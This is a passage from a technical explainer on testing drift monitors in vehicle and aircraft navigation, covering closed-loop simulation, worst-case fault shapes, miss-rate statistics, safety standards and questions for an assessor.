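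A replay can still be used to measure how quickly a test on the innovations reacts, because the mean innovation in the lane example doesn't depend on the vehicle's path. But testing whether the fallback mode works requires a closed loop, in which the software's commands move the vehicle.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) built such a loop in *FaultGene*. A simulator sends camera images to driving software that runs on a real embedded computer, and the software's commands steer the simulated car. The setup can delay timestamps and misalign cameras by a chosen amount. Raising the share of dropped camera frames from 1% to 10% cut the success rate from 100% to 89% in sharp bends, and from 97% to 55% when overtaking. A test that covered only bends would have made the fault look much less serious.

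Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write test scenarios from a description of the fault's type, start time and severity. In its overtaking scenarios, the car succeeded 62% of the time at the higher loss rate, so the generated tests were somewhat too easy. For slow drift, the description would also need to include how the severity grows.

A closed-loop test can also measure how much warning a monitor gives. In the drone simulations of *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, the alarm for a growing inertial bias came an average of 6.8 seconds before visible instability. Replaying a recording of a healthy flight could not have produced this figure, because the drone in the recording never becomes unstable.

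### A sample test grid

For the lane vehicle, a first grid might look like this:

| What varies | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensor | Position sensor, wheel-speed sensor, clock, position and wheel-speed sensors together | 4 |
| Rate | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the expected rate | 6 |
| Shape | Ramp, accelerating error, ramp that stops, slow wave as from heating and cooling | 4 |
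| Start | At start-up, after 20 minutes, just after a gap in the position readings | 3 |
| Driving | Steady speed, bends, stop-and-go traffic, weak satellite reception | 4 |

This gives 4 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 1,152 combinations. Running each one ten times, with different noise each time, makes 11,520 runs. At half an hour per run, they take 5,760 hours on one computer, or about two and a half days on 100. Measuring false alarms requires additional runs without any fault.

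For the position sensor, the drift rates run from 0.0125 to 0.4 m per second, all below the 0.6 m per second at which the mean innovation reaches the gate. At the slowest rate, the estimate reaches the 3 m alert limit about four minutes after the drift begins. The half hour also leaves room for 20 healthy minutes before the drift, which matter because some monitors react more slowly after a long healthy period.

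Some errors take far longer to build up. The Patriot's clock error took 20 hours to become dangerous. A tester can start the run with the 20-hour error already present instead of simulating all of that time.

### Why common tests miss slow drift

Short runs can end before the drift does any harm. After one minute of the usual drift, the lane vehicle's estimate is wrong by 2.8 m, just inside the alert limit, so the run counts as a pass even with the monitor switched off. Errors measured over short excerpts can also mislead. In the safety cage tests by Gomez and colleagues, the camera-based system had smaller errors during faults than over whole drives because the fault periods were only parts of each drive, which gave its normal drift less time to accumulate.

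Simulated sensors are often unrealistically accurate. According to Gomez and colleagues, the built-in satellite sensor of the CARLA driving simulator only adds noise to the true position. They replaced it with simulated satellite signals that included atmospheric delays and blocking by buildings. DART's simulated receiver was also too accurate, because its velocity readings were perfect. If a simulated reference sensor doesn't drift, the monitor appears to detect drift faster than it would with a real one.

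Many tests inject only one fault at a time, as Gomez and colleagues did. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier tools covered combined faults only marginally. Two drifts can mask each other completely. Suppose the lane vehicle's position sensor drifts forward by 0.05 m per second while worn tyres make the wheel-speed sensor read half a percent too high. At 10 m per second, both errors grow at the same rate in the same direction, so the mean innovation is zero. After ten minutes the estimate is wrong by 30 m, and no test on these innovations can detect it.

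A simulation can also lack a closed loop. CARLA's own autopilot drove the car in the safety cage tests, so the fused position probably did not affect where the car went.

### Finding the worst-case shape

A grid contains only the shapes that its designer thought of. For a simple filter, algebra can find the shape that does the most damage while remaining hardest to detect. In the lane example, every update adds K times the innovation to the estimate's error, so after n readings the average error is

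e(n) = K [ν(1) + ν(2) + … + ν(n)]

where ν(j) is now the mean innovation that the fault causes at reading j. A test that sums the squared innovations responds to ν(1)² + ν(2)² + … + ν(n)². For a given sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when all the values are equal. The worst fault therefore keeps the innovation constant, and the sensor error that does this is a small jump followed by a ramp.

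The size of the error a monitor can miss depends heavily on the shape of the injected drift. With a sum over ten minutes and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, the test has an even chance of missing a lasting jump of about 7 m (although the gate would reject it). It is equally likely to miss a jump of 0.5 m followed by a ramp of 0.1 m per second, which leaves the estimate wrong by about 60 m. A team that tests only with jumps would therefore underestimate the error its monitor can miss by a factor of roughly eight.

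Duenas Arana, Abdul Hafez and colleagues (2019), in *Recursive Integrity Monitoring for Mobile Robot Localization Safety*, solve the general problem for a robot that finds its position from landmarks. Their method looks for the fault with the largest slope:

slope = (mean error of the estimate)² / λ

Here λ measures how strongly the fault raises the sum of squared innovations over a recent window. A matrix formula gives the worst combination of sensor errors in that window. The software then tries different sizes of this combination, because a tiny fault does no harm and a huge one triggers the alarm. It assumes that errors from before the window have the worst possible effect on the estimate.

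In a simulation, a longer window lowered the calculated risk, because that assumption had to cover less of the past. The risk peaked where the robot passed from widely spaced landmarks to closely spaced ones, so the grid should include extra runs at such places.

The worst-case fault history changes as the filter runs. In *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates*, Nam, Min and colleagues (2026) point out that software has to recompute it at every step, and that this takes more computation over time. For faults in inertial and other sensors used for the prediction, they propose a monitor that takes less computation and needs only the current innovation. It is equivalent to comparing the filter's position with one calculated from the current measurements alone, so it depends on those measurements being free of faults.

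No such formula exists for a complete driving system, but software can search for bad cases by simulation. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

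| Source of the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning that seeks collisions | 300 | 94.6% |
| Generative model that seeks varied, likely collisions | 300 | 3.1% |

In five of the nine collisions the generative model found, the truck could still have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attribute these five to the planner.

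Random noise imitates drift especially poorly. A drifting sensor routinely produces 60 errors in a row with the same sign, but the chance that 60 independent errors would do so is less than one in 10¹⁷. To find dangerous drifts, a team can use the same kind of search but allow only errors that change no faster than the rates on its list.

### How much evidence clean runs give

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction p of drifts. The probability that it catches all of n independent drifts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

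(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The bank of sixty windows caught a drift in all 100 of its runs, which supports a miss rate below 3%. Aviation methods aim for 0.1%, and supporting that would take about 3,000 runs without a miss.

Misses raise the number of runs needed:

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show 1 in 100 | Runs needed to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
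| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The team has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

A test plan that allows no misses also fails many good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a miss.

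The bound applies to the mixture of drifts that the team tested. If all 11,520 runs of the sample grid are clean, the average miss rate across the grid is below 0.03%. But each combination has only ten runs, which support a miss rate below 26%. The monitor could miss a quarter of the slow ramps in stop-and-go traffic and still pass all ten runs. Running every combination 3,000 times would take 100 computers about two years, so extra runs are better used on the combinations where the monitor raises the alarm latest. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs likewise support a collision rate below 0.15% under random noise, but that bound does not cover the errors that their searches found.

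The runs also need to be independent. A hundred versions of one recording with different added noise all come from the same road, weather and sensor unit, so they count as one run for any result that depends on those factors.

The required miss rate depends on how often drifts occur. If a drift occurs once per 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000, an undetected drift occurs once per 10 million hours. Reid and colleagues derived a target for cars of one localization failure per 100 million hours. At the same drift rate, meeting that target would require a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and demonstrating it would take about 30,000 injected-drift runs without a miss.

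### What the standards require

For road vehicles, Possenti and colleagues explain that the international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that are inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken. They assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental effects such as snow to ISO 21448. Slow drift falls under both, because an environmental effect can cause a calibration fault, as when heat bends a bracket. A team that applies the two standards separately could overlook this combination.

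UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. These road standards let the manufacturer choose the rates and shapes of the injected drift and the number of test runs.

A draft aviation standard for satellite receivers, ED-259B/DO-401A, sets out far more specific tests. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) explains those for receivers that check satellites against each other. Each trial simulates one hour and injects a fault whose pattern across the satellites is close to the worst case. The fault grows as a ramp until the position error would reach 1.5 times the protection level. The ramp passes through every fault size up to that point, so it can't skip the one that a particular receiver handles worst. If the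 protection level is 100 m and faults last an hour on average, the ramp grows by about 0.08 m per second, which is slow drift.

A trial fails if the error exceeds the protection level without an alert. The permitted probability of failure is 1 in 10 million per hour, and testing that directly would take more than 300 million trials, or about 36,000 years of simulated flight. The draft therefore makes faults far more common in the simulation than in reality and raises the permitted failure rate by the same factor, to 8.3 in 100,000. About 380,000 trials are then enough. A receiver that just meets the requirement would average 32 failures and one twice as bad would average 63, so the draft sets the limit at 45. Each has about a 1% chance of being misjudged.

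This scaling works because the standard specifies how often each kind of satellite fault occurs. Few makers of cars or drones have such figures for their sensors.

### Can testing be enough?

A test can include only faults that someone has thought of or that a search happens to find. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that military autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", because the systems depend on data similar to their development data, which battlefields will not always supply. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, soldiers can watch for errors that appeared in testing but have no reason to suspect any others.

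UNIDIR's earlier paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) draws a similar conclusion from the structure of complex systems. When many parts are interconnected and a change in one immediately affects the next, small errors can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators see in time. Adding backup parts has not prevented such accidents. DART's chain of small faults fits this description well.

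Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add that testing can mislead because repeatedly tuning a system in its test environment can worsen its performance elsewhere, even in environments that the training data covered. They also warn that such systems can degrade after deployment in ways that operators can't detect.

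Navigation engineers reply that they don't need to foresee the cause of an error if they can limit its effect. The method of Duenas Arana and colleagues assumes nothing about the shape of a fault, and a protection level covers a loose cable as well as an ageing clock. But both depend on other assumptions. Duenas Arana and colleagues assume Gaussian noise of known size, independent faults and a known probability, typically about 1 in 1,000, that the software mistakes some other object for a given landmark.

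*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It calculates protection levels for an aircraft that finds its position and orientation from runway points, which a neural network locates in a camera image. Without an assumption about which points can be wrong, the protection level is infinite, because some errors fit a false position perfectly and leave no residual.

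Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so the equivalent of two coordinates is left for checking. Two wrong corners can introduce errors in four coordinates, so the check can't detect some combinations of these errors, and those combinations can move the computed position or orientation without limit. A shadow across one end of the runway might affect two corners at once.

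Holland Michel is right that no finite set of tests can rule out an unforeseen failure. But calling failures "inevitable" leaves open how often they happen and how much harm they do, and the report is about systems that interpret a battlefield, which is harder than measuring a position. The engineers have shown that they can bound a measurement's error even when they don't know its cause. Instead of listing every possible cause, they list which measurements can be wrong together, but this shorter list can also be incomplete. On the Airbus A321, two of three vanes froze at once, so a bound that assumed one faulty vane would not have held.

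For slow drift in position, the engineers' approach is stronger, as long as the team looks for common causes and keeps checking its assumed fault rates against operating records. It is much less useful for a neural network that decides whether an object is a person, because nobody has reliable fault probabilities for such decisions and the error isn't a distance that software can bound.

### Questions for an assessor

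- What is the slowest drift that the monitor catches before the alert limit, and what limits the damage from one slightly slower?
- Did the state estimate steer the vehicle during the tests, or did the team replay recordings?
- Did every simulated sensor, including the reference, have the biases that the team measured on real units?
- Which sensors drifted together in the tests, and how did the team choose them?
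- Which fault shape is worst for this particular monitor, and who calculated or searched for it?
- How many independent runs did each combination get, and how many of them were misses?
- Which simultaneous faults does the protection level leave out, and what evidence shows that they are rare?
- Did the runs continue through the alarm and the fallback mode until the vehicle was safe?
- Has anyone changed a gain, gate, threshold or reset rule since the tests?
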